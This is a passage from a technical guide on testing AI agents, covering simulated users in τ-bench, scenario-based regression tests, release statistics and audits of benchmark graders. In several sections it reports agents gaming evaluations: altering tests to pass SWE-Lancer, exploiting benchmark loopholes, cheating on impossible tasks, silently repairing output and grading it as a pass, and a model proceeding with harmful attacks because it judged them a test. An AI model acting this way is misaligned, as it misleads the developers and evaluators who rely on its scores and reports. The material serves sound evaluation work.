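| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The lower overall error rate in telecom is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in critical errors is much less certain, since it rests on six retail conversations and three telecom ones. Telecom also differs from retail in its tasks and policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the user's tools. But a simulated user that can check the phone has less to make up, which plausibly explains at least part of the improvement.

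Critical errors by the simulated user limit the score an agent can get. If the simulated user makes the task impossible in 12% of conversations, even a perfect agent will pass only about 88% of trials. A tester can estimate this limit by reading a sample of failed trials and counting those the simulated user caused. Fixing the simulated user's instructions and rerunning all the trials is then better than discarding only those failures.

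Barres and colleagues also measured how much harder the telecom tasks become when the agent has to guide a simulated customer. In the version used for comparison, the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled every tool itself, including those on the customer's phone. Having to guide the customer lowered the success rate by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini.

Difficulty in giving instructions explains only part of that drop. The written summary included the criteria for success, which the agent otherwise had to work out from the conversation, and the simulated customer's critical errors could account for a few points. In a third version, the agent received the full list of correct steps but still had to guide the customer. Both models, especially o4-mini, did better than in the normal version, so working out the solution was also part of the difficulty.

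The size of the drop is also specific to those models. Claude Opus 4.5 scores nearly perfectly on the telecom tasks, so any drop for it must be very small. The method is still useful for a developer whose agent does badly with customers. If the agent also fails when it controls all the tools, improving how it talks to customers won't be enough.

### Simulated users compared with real people

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated users in τ-bench with paid participants who played the customer. Both used the original tasks, some of which have known faults.

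In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the user. The same GPT-4o agent had a success rate of 67.0% on all 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that compared its agent's score with a published one could therefore conclude that its agent was better when only the simulated customer was different.

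They then chose 18 retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person attempted four tasks with the GPT-4o agent. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was, by design, 50% with a simulated user, and it was 45.2% with participants in the United States.

Although the averages were similar, success rates with the simulated user and with people differed widely on some tasks. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of trials with people on tasks it had never completed with the simulated user, and in only 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time. Across the six levels of success with the simulated user, the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

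Some of this gap would appear even if simulated users behaved exactly like people. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated trials. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five, so some tasks in the "never completed" group were probably easier than they looked. Running a second set of simulated trials on the same tasks would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

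The agent also succeeded more often with White speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of trials) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). This difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% compared with 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance. No single simulated customer could reproduce the results for both groups of American speakers, and an average over all users can hide poor service to some of them.

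In a broader comparison, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States attempt all 165 retail and airline tasks with a GPT-5.2 agent, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of trials with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of trials. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor role-play rather than greater realism.

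The conversations show why simulated customers can be easier to serve. When asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and explained that the order number was unavailable. The person needed eight turns to finish and the simulated customer needed three. Across all conversations, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%. When the agent made mistakes, people complained or flatly repeated themselves, while simulated customers tended to apologise and suggest something else.

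Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users and 24% of those with people. With people, the most common source of failure was the user, who might misunderstand the task or carry out only part of it. A developer who reads only simulated conversations may therefore work on the agent's tool calls when customers mostly need it to ask clearer questions.

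A simulated user can give a realistic success rate without sounding human. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with each simulated user to its rate with people. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the average gap was 9.6 points, little more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. Yet GPT-4o's style was among the least human of the models they tested. The newer GPT-5.1 wrote somewhat more like a person but had a gap of 17.2 points.

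Telling a simulated user to act more like a person can make the success rate less realistic. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. Its politeness and its habit of revealing details early moved closer to human levels, but it expressed doubt about twice as often as people did, and the gap in success rates between simulated and human users grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues tried a narrower change, asking simulated users to be less polite, and this reduced the gap for some of the groups that the simulated users had represented worst.

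In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants' judgments of success also differed from the τ-bench grader's scores. Participants judged 70.6% of the trials that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Grading errors probably explain some of these differences, but participants didn't compare the final database with the reference outcome, so they could also have missed mistakes such as a wrong refund.

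Even the human results may be too favourable. Participants were playing a part and had no money or travel plans at stake. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to remove conversations in which people played the role poorly, and this filtering may have excluded some of the careless or confusing customers that a real service deals with.

Each study tested only one agent with human participants. The studies therefore show that simulated users can distort an agent's success rate, but not how often this would rank two agents in the wrong order. If an easy simulated customer adds about ten points to every agent's score, the ranking stays the same. The ranking could change if one agent is much better than another at dealing with vague or impatient people.

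Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people attempt a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the agents rank the same in both tests, the cheaper one is probably good enough for choosing between them. Cost is the main reason to keep simulated users. When Barres and colleagues published τ²-bench, running all 279 tasks once cost about $40, including the simulated user.

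### When an agent recognises a test

An agent may notice that its customers and records aren't real and behave differently. It might be more careful because it expects someone to grade its work, or less careful because it believes no one can be harmed. Its measured success rate may then differ from its success rate with real customers.

Some of the evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in which AISI recreated the situation from its July 2026 test in a simulation. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less pronounced behaviour.

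A model's stated belief that it is in a test is therefore a poor reason to discount what it does there. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. But their experiments concern attacks on people, and don't show how much recognising a test changes an agent's success rate on refunds or hotel bookings.

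Sometimes the instructions tell the agent that its environment is simulated. In four other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. A tester should confirm that such statements are true before the first trial, and leave them out when the agent doesn't need them.

A builder can also remove obvious signs of a test, such as customers who all have addresses at example.com or a shop whose orders all date from the same morning. Searching trajectories for words like "simulated" and "test" will find some of the trials in which the agent noticed the test, but not all, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when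 asked. For an agent already in service, a more direct check is to recreate some real requests in the simulated environment and see whether the agent handles them the same way.

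## Running scenarios as integration tests during development

Once a team has a simulated environment, it can run the same scenarios every time it changes the agent. A new prompt, tool or model can break something that used to work, and rerunning the scenarios can help developers catch the failure before customers do. Integration tests serve the same purpose in ordinary software.

### Integration testing in ordinary software

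A *unit test* checks a single function or class, such as a function that adds tax to a fare on a travel website. An *integration test* checks that several parts work together, and an *end-to-end test* follows a complete user workflow, from searching for a flight to receiving the ticket. Suppose the booking code sends prices in dollars but the payment code expects cents. Both pass their unit tests, but the website charges $3 for a $300 flight, and only a test that runs the two together will catch the mistake.

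*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual structure of a test as arrange, act and assert. The test sets up a starting state, runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. Developers often replace outside services with stand-ins called *test doubles* or *mocks*. A mock payment service moves no money and gives the same reply every time.

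An agent scenario has the same three stages as an integration test: the starting state, the trial and the grading. When a test of ordinary code fails, someone has usually broken something, but an agent can fail a scenario it passed an hour earlier even when nothing has changed.

### Three layers of agent tests

Scenario is an open-source framework for testing agents. Its developer recommends three layers of tests in LangWatch's *What are Agent Simulations?*

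The bottom layer consists of ordinary software tests, mainly for the agent's tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of tests for a web-search tool, which check that a query returns results, an empty query raises an error, a failed connection produces an error message, and the tool retries after reaching a rate limit. These tests don't use a language model, so they are fast and should pass every time.

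Developers can test the harness in the same way by replacing the model with a program that returns fixed replies. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines such replies with assertions about the agent's recorded execution. Such tests can show whether the harness handles a malformed tool call, but not how often a real model produces one.

The middle layer measures individual components whose output varies. For a support agent, a developer might collect 200 customer questions and count how often the document search returns the right policy page.

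In the top layer, the whole agent works through a scenario. These tests are the slowest and most expensive, and a failure doesn't show which part is at fault, but they catch problems that appear only when the parts work together. Hasan and colleagues describe an imaginary home assistant that turns on the lights when its user remarks that it is too dark to read. After an unannounced update to the model, the assistant sometimes asks whether the user would like a lamp on instead. Separate tests of the lighting tool and the politeness of the reply could still pass, but a scenario test that checks whether the lights are on would fail.

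### What developers test now

Studies of open-source projects suggest that developers mostly test tools and the code that coordinates the work. Hasan and colleagues examined Python tests from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications and found that these parts received more than 70% of the testing effort. Model-based planning received less than 5%, and prompts appeared in about 1% of the tests.

Prompts may not be quite as neglected as that figure suggests, because some projects evaluate them separately. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 popular agent projects and found conventional tests in 137 and some form of evaluation, benchmark or simulated attack in 78. Only eight projects had tests for attempts to manipulate the agent, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and tests of tool failures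 over several steps were also rare. These counts cover only what the projects published and don't measure how well the tests worked.

Even the ordinary code around the model often has few tests. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied ten large agents and picked out the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads its tool calls. On average, the projects' own tests ran 44% of those lines. When the researchers planted small faults there, the tests detected 34% of them, ranging from 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code.

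Xiong and colleagues then built a program that writes tests for this code. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of them when the paper was submitted. A whole-agent scenario could easily miss such a bug for months if the model rarely produces the output that triggers it, which is a good reason to keep all three layers.

Teams with agents in service have relied heavily on people to evaluate them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had no fixed set of tasks with expected results. These teams used customer feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. In the paper's survey, 74% of the 31 practitioners who answered the relevant question said that people checked the agent's output. The data are from 2025 and come largely from the researchers' own networks,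 so current practice may differ.

### One scenario, step by step

The scenario below is invented, but several of its checks come from a support example in LangWatch's *Simulation-Based Testing for AI Agents*. A customer has received an order with a broken kettle. The test database contains the order, and a mock payment service times out whenever the agent tries to issue a refund.

| Step | What happens | What the test then checks |
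|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed message reports a problem with an order, and the agent replies | A support ticket exists |
| 2 | The simulated customer asks for a refund, and the conversation runs freely for up to three turns | The agent has looked up the returns policy |
| 3 | The agent tries to issue the refund, and the payment service times out | The agent hasn't told the customer that the refund went through |
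| 4 | The payment service recovers, and a fixed message asks for a new kettle instead of the money | The agent has ordered one replacement |
| 5 | A fixed message asks for a human to handle a complaint about the delay | The agent has passed the case to a human |
| 6 | The conversation ends | The database contains one replacement and no refund, and the rest of the order is unchanged |

The timeout and the change of request are harder to handle together than separately. An agent might sensibly plan to retry the refund later and also handle the replacement correctly. If it does both, the customer gets a new kettle and a refund. That agent would pass step 4 but fail the final check.

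In Scenario, a test like this is a list of commands that run in order, as LangWatch's *Scripted Simulations* explains. The developer can write a user message in advance or have a simulated user write it. Another command lets the conversation run freely for a set number of turns. Between turns, the developer can insert functions that read the messages and tool calls so far, query a database or change how a mock behaves. A language-model judge can also check stated criteria at any point. If all the criteria are met, the script continues. Otherwise, the trial fails and stops immediately.

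Stopping early saves money but leaves the later steps untested. A developer who wants to know how often the agent handles the changed request should record the earlier failure and let the conversation continue.

Fixed messages make trials easier to compare, but they can stop fitting what the agent has done. If the agent has already ordered a new kettle in step 2, the customer's request for one in step 4 will be confusing. Simulated messages adapt to the agent's actions, although simulated users make mistakes. LangWatch recommends mixing the two.

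Checks between turns can also be too strict. A good agent might ask for the order number before opening a ticket, and the check in step 1 would wrongly fail it. That check belongs at the end unless company policy requires a ticket at first contact.

The test also needs to confirm that the agent attempted the refund. If it didn't, it never encountered the timeout, so a pass is no evidence that it can recover from one.

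### Mocked services and injected faults

A developer can replace different parts of the system, depending on what the test is for. LangWatch's *Mocking External Dependencies* describes the options in this table.

| What the developer replaces | What runs normally | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The model and the harness | Bugs inside the tool |
| The outside service behind a tool | The model, the harness and the tool | Changes to the real service |
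| The model | The harness and the tools | Anything the real model would do differently |

For the kettle scenario, the best choice is to replace the payment service with a mock, because the tool itself may mishandle the timeout. The mock should return replies in the same format as the real service, including its error messages. But it reflects only what the developer knew when writing it, so if the payment company renames a field, the scenario will still pass even though the product will break. A few regular tests against the payment company's own test system would reveal this.

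Tool failures deserve several scenarios because failure to recover from errors was the main cause of failed trials in Microsoft's ThinkingBox results. LangWatch's examples make a mock fail with a timeout or a rate-limit error. Another example adds an error message directly to the conversation, which tests how the model responds but bypasses the harness code that would normally handle the error.

After a real timeout, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through. A second version of the kettle scenario could have the mock record the refund and then time out. An agent that retries without checking would refund the customer twice.

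Checking the agent's response for keywords can also let failures pass. In LangWatch's sample timeout test, the agent passes if its reply contains any of several words, including "error", "failed" and "issue". A reply of "I've resolved the issue" would pass even if that were false. It would be much safer to check the database for a refund and have a judge decide whether the agent described the situation truthfully.

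Scenario can also store the model's replies and reuse them in later runs, which makes tests cheap and repeatable while a developer works on the surrounding code. But a team should turn this caching off when measuring how often the agent succeeds, because reused replies repeat the same success or failure.

### Generated scenarios

A language model can also write the scenarios. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* describes a process in which a model reads the agent's instructions and tool definitions and produces test cases. Each test case has the user's first message and a hidden plan, which covers the user's goals and how the user should react to certain questions. The developer can request particular situations, such as customers who start booking a flight and then change their minds, and can edit the resulting test cases. A simulated user then acts out each plan while the software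 records the agent's messages and tool calls.

Google Cloud's generated cases quickly give a new team a varied set of conversations, but they contain no reference outcome and no checks between turns, so the developer still has to decide what counts as success. The cases are also based on the agent's instructions, so if those don't mention damaged goods, the generated customers may not either.

By default, the conversation stops after five turns. The kettle scenario could easily need more, so a developer should raise the limit before counting unfinished conversations as failures.

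### Where the first scenarios come from

Anthropic recommends basing the first test tasks on whatever the team already checks by hand before a release. If the agent is already in use, the next sources are the bug tracker and support queue, starting with the problems that affect customers most. In Pan and colleagues' study, five of the interviewed teams had built a set of test tasks, and four of those had assembled it from material such as logs, support tickets and existing test cases.

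To turn a support ticket into a scenario, a developer recreates the customer's records with invented personal details, states what the customer wanted, and writes down the correct outcome. Scenario can also load an old conversation and continue from there. This works best when the old conversation stops just before the agent's mistake and a simulated user takes over, because the real customer's later messages respond to things the new agent may never write.

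Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks enough to start with, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. If a new prompt fixes ten of 30 scenarios and breaks one, for example, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the prompt had made no real difference. Changes to a mature agent are harder to measure. If a change fixes two scenarios and breaks one, the team has learned almost nothing about whether the agent has improved, and needs more scenarios or more trials.

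### From capability suite to regression suite

A *capability suite* contains tasks the agent can't yet do reliably. Its success rate should start low, leaving room for improvement. A *regression suite* contains tasks the agent already handles, and its success rate should stay close to 100%. Descript, a video-editing company that Anthropic uses as an example, runs a separate suite for each purpose.

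Once the agent passes a capability task nearly every time, the team can move that task to the regression suite. The capability suite then needs harder tasks. The code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests didn't show the model's gains on longer, more complex work.

A short run of successes is weak evidence that a task is ready to move. After 20 passes in a row, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. About 150 consecutive passes would support a rate of 98% or more. Few teams will want to wait that long. A team can instead move a task after 20 or 30 passes, keep counting, and move it back if it starts failing every week.

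Teams can run the regression suite automatically after every change. *AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills, the written procedures that an agent consults. The researchers found that an agent might notice a fault in a skill during the test, quietly repair the output and then grade the repaired version as a pass. These repairs may have helped the user, but they hid the broken skill from its developer. When the researchers separated the agent that did the work from the grader and recorded every repair, they found that apparent success rates of 100% had concealed failures on the first attempt.

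### Deciding whether to release

Suppose a regression suite has 50 scenarios, and a healthy agent passes each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. If the team runs every scenario once and requires them all to pass, the agent gets through with probability

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

This rule would block almost two out of three good releases, and developers would soon start ignoring it.

Many teams rerun failed tests. LangWatch's sample tests include a setting that reruns a failed test up to twice, so one success in three attempts is enough. This almost never blocks a healthy agent, but a scenario that has fallen to 60% still passes 94% of the time. Requiring two passes in three is stricter. A scenario with success rate *p* then passes with probability

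p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is 99.9% for a healthy scenario and 65% for one that has fallen to 60%. The table compares these rules with two stricter ones.

| Rule for each scenario | All 50 healthy scenarios pass | A scenario at 60% passes | Trials for a healthy suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 36% | 60% | 50 |
| One pass in up to three tries | over 99.9% | 94% | about 51 |
| Two passes in three | 94% | 65% | 150 |
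| Eight passes in ten | 96% | 17% | 500 |
| Three passes in three or, after any failure, eight in ten new trials | 99.7% | 35% | about 180 |

The last rule is a reasonable default. It requires extra trials only for scenarios that have already failed once. Compared with the two-in-three rule, it uses about 30 more trials and roughly halves the chance of missing a serious decline. The first failure still counts in the published success rate, and the extra trials affect only whether the release goes ahead.

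A team that can run more trials can decide after each one whether to continue. *AgentAssay* (2026) does this with the sequential probability ratio test. After every trial, the test compares how well two possible success rates, here 98% and 60%, fit the results so far. A pass is about 1.6 times as likely at 98% as at 60% (0.98/0.60), and a failure is 20 times as likely at 60% as at 98% (0.40/0.02).

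If the team accepts about a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a healthy scenario and a 5% chance of missing a declined one, seven straight passes clear a scenario. If one of the early trials fails, clearing it takes 13 passes. Three failures in a row flag the scenario. Testing a healthy suite takes about 400 trials, fewer than the eight-in-ten rule requires, and that rule misses more than three times as many declines.

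A small decline across all scenarios can pass rules that are applied to each scenario separately. If all 50 scenarios fell from 98% to 90%, the suite would still pass the default rule 38% of the time. The team should also count total failures in the first 150 trials, where a healthy agent averages three. Blocking the release at nine or more failures would stop a healthy agent about 0.3% of the time and catch the decline about 97% of the time. These calculations assume independent trials.

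Hundreds of trials are too many to run after every small edit, so a team might run part of the suite each time and all of it before a release. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares 14 ways to choose that part, including random choice. None of them needs past results or a trial run of the agent, so a team could use any of them with a new agent.

Two kinds of failure should block a release immediately, whatever the success rate. The first is a failed unit test of ordinary code, which nearly always means a bug because chance plays no part. The second is serious harm, such as a refund to the wrong person, the disclosure of another customer's data or an account change without an identity check. A successful rerun doesn't make such harm acceptable. Someone should read the trajectory, and the release should wait until the team has fixed the cause or shown that the grader was wrong.

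Scenarios alone can't rule out rare harm. If an agent sends money to the wrong person in 1% of trials, three trials will reveal it only about 3% of the time, and a 1% rate is still plausible even after 300 trials without an incident. The payment tool should therefore refuse any refund to an account that doesn't match the order. Dai and colleagues recommend giving each such safeguard a test that fails if someone removes it. These tests don't need a language model, so they can run after every change.

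## Checking that a pass means success and a fail means failure

Running a scenario ten times instead of once reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help if the reference outcome is wrong. The grader will give the same wrong verdict ten times, and the team will be more confident in blocking a good release or shipping a bad one.

### Two conditions for a valid test

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use agent tests. The checklist is based on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a trial if and only if the agent completed the task.

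| | Too easy to pass | Too hard to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | An agent finds the answer in a leftover file | The task needs a web page that no longer exists |
| Outcome validity | The grader passes code that doesn't work (a false pass) | The grader rejects a correct total because of its format (a false failure) |

Zhu and colleagues drew up the checklist from earlier reports of faults, their own experience and a review of 17 widely used tests. They then applied it to ten tests, including τ-bench, SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten had gaps in how they reported results, and eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design. Some of the errors were large, such as the 31-point overstatement in KernelBench.

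The researchers chose popular tests with public code, and at least one, τ-bench, has since had major repairs, so the figure of seven out of ten can't be applied to agent tests in general. But later audits of other well-known tests have also found faults in a large share of tasks.

### How grading errors change a success rate

Let p be an agent's true success rate, a the share of real successes that the grader fails, and b the share of real failures that it passes. Then

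measured success rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

With 10% false failures and 5% false passes, the results are as follows.

| True success rate | Measured success rate | Share of recorded failures that were really successes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.8% | 67% |
| 80% | 73% | 30% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 22% | 3% |

The grader scores the strong agents too low and the weakest one slightly too high. It also narrows the gaps between agents, because its error rates, a and b, multiply every difference by 1 − a − b, or 0.85. The true gap between the second and third agents is 30 points, but the measured gap is 25.5.

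The last column helps explain why grading faults often go unnoticed until a strong agent takes the test. When an agent actually succeeds half the time, nine out of ten of its recorded failures are genuine, and a developer who reads a few may see nothing wrong. Most recorded failures are grading errors once the agent succeeds 95% of the time.

A tester who has measured both error rates can reverse the calculation:

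p = (measured success rate − b) / (1 − a − b).

For the second agent, this gives (0.73 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.80. But the correction needs each agent's own error rates, which can differ between agents. Suppose agent A really succeeds in 60% of trials and agent B in 55%, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of each agent's successes. It passes 5% of A's failures but 20% of B's, because B is better at making unfinished work look finished. A then scores 56% and B scores 58.5%, so the worse agent ranks higher.

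### Running the oracle solution and the do-nothing agent

An audit should begin with checks that don't need a real agent, because they take few resources and are easy to interpret. Each task's oracle solution should pass, and the tester should investigate any failure before running agents on that task.

An agent that does nothing should fail every task that requires an action. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues ran such an agent on τ-bench. It passed the refusal tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. Its airline score was higher than the 35% they report for an agent based on the model o3-mini-high.

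This makes other airline scores hard to interpret. An agent that scores 50% might have passed all the tasks with forbidden requests by failing to act. It would then have passed only 19% of the other tasks (12 of every 62). The tester can report those forbidden-request tasks separately and can require the agent to tell the customer that the change isn't possible, which an agent that does nothing would fail to do. WebArena had a similar fault, because its language-model judge accepted an empty reply for tasks with no available answer.

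### Trying to pass without doing the work

The next step is to try to get a passing score by cheating, before an agent does. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software work, without completing any tasks, by altering the tests that would later grade it. KernelBench left correct answers in memory that the agent's program could access.

A team at Berkeley built an agent to exploit such weaknesses. It scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). Ordinary agents may not do this, but their scores on these benchmarks are hard to trust until someone checks how they got them.

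The main protection is to keep the tests and reference outcomes where the agent can't read or change them, and to grade from outside the agent's environment after the agent has stopped. The tester should then repeat the attack, because closing one route may leave another open.

Evaluators can also measure how often agents cheat by giving them tasks that no one can complete honestly, for example because the tests contradict the instruction, so that every pass is a false pass. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

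### Looking at tasks with odd results

After running several agents, the tester can sort the tasks by which agents passed them. A task that no agent passes may be broken, as several in Terminal-Bench 2.0 turned out to be.

Tasks that agents pass surprisingly often are also worth checking. In CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at an attack that required making a website contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could contact the server themselves, which the grader counted as a successful attack. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

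Tasks on which weak agents beat strong ones are especially useful for finding grading errors. In some of METR's time-horizon tasks, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Anthropic reports that models such as Claude lost credit for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

To find tasks that weaker agents pass more often than stronger ones, the tester can split the agents into two halves by overall success rate and compare the halves on each task. If the weaker half passes a task 60% of the time and the stronger half only 20%, someone should read the task and some of the trials. With only a few agents, some of these reversals will be due to chance. Others will occur because a strong agent found a valid solution that the task's author missed, as with the basic economy ticket in τ²-bench.

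### Reading trajectories

Testers can use odd success rates to decide where to look, but they usually have to read the transcripts to find the cause. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 transcripts of agents based on nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one every turn. Success rates alone would have hidden these differences, and some of the failures were weak evidence about the models' ability to hack.

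The tester should read a random sample of passes as well as failures. A team that reviews only failures will correct errors that lower its score but miss the false passes that raise it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found a substantial number of false failures among 150 trajectories from five tests, but it sampled only trials that had scored 0, so it could not detect false passes.

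Reading both kinds also gives an estimate of the true success rate. Suppose an agent scores 70%, and the tester reads 50 passes and 50 failures. If 47 of the passes are genuine and five of the failures were really successes, the estimate is

0.70 × 47/50 + 0.30 × 5/50 = 0.688.

About 7% of all verdicts are wrong, but the errors nearly cancel, so a tester who looked only at the change in the total would miss them.

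Language models can help review trajectories when there are too many for people to read. CAISI gives its reviewer models the full record of each trial, the original score and information about the intended solution. The models flag suspected problems, explain each one and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. They also list the relevant messages, so a person can check a flag without reading the whole trial. For its published results, CAISI counted a problem if the average confidence was at least 5. This kind of review can also uncover simpler faults, such as a broken tool.

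The reviewers' instructions need regular updates. In *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in conversation with users, researchers read trajectories after every batch of trials and add rules for new problems, which takes about one person-day per batch. Their audit records suspicious behaviour but rejects the score only if the behaviour changed the verdict. For example, an agent keeps its score if it tries to look up a solution, finds the page blocked and then does the work properly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) similarly requires evidence that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it and that this affected its score.

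### Correct code that fails the tests

Faults can survive a careful review, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, then selecting 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit of 138 problems that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported.

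The engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults.

In one problem, the agent must make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check the diagrams. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three separate faults in the mathematics library SymPy. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

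The 59.4% is a share of the problems that a strong model often failed, not of the whole test. It corresponds to 82 problems, about 16% of the 500. If no agent could pass those 82 without inside information, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, close to the 80.9% that the best model had reached by then.

OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested had seen some of the problems in training, since they could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added to the web framework Django around version 4.1. An unfair test can therefore favour a model that was trained on the answer over one that has to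 rely on programming ability alone.

OpenAI stopped reporting the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best success rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro as well. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In the first, software agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers examined each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

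Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and weak tests that accepted incomplete work. They disagreed most about the weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of faulty tasks may be higher.

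Agents can pass some broken tasks. A success rate of 80.3% means 587 passes, but only 531 tasks are sound, even using the lower count of broken tasks. At least 56 passes therefore came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. In some of these, the agent may have correctly guessed an unstated requirement, and in others an incomplete solution may have passed weak tests.

### Wrong reference outcomes in τ-bench

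When a test compares final states, a wrong reference outcome can cause both false passes and false failures. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited τ-bench's airline and retail tasks for Amazon and published a corrected version. In one retail task, policy allows an exchange only for a different version of the product, but the reference outcome included exchanging an item for itself. In an airline task, policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the reservation has been changed or cancelled. The customer wanted neither, but the reference outcome included a $150 certificate. In both tasks, an agent would fail if it followed the policy and pass if it broke the policy in the way that matched the reference outcome.

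Princeton HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the 26 original airline tasks without known faults and describes what was wrong with the other 24. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details or required cancelling flights that policy protects. Other tasks were ambiguous or requested actions that were impossible because the dates had already passed.

Each version has a leaderboard with 13 agents. Success rates range from 21.3% to 58.8% on all 50 tasks and from 32.1% to 83.1% on the 26 clean ones. Without the faulty tasks, scores are higher and differ more between agents, as the formula for grading errors predicts. The faulty tasks may also have been harder than average, so the repairs may not explain the whole change.

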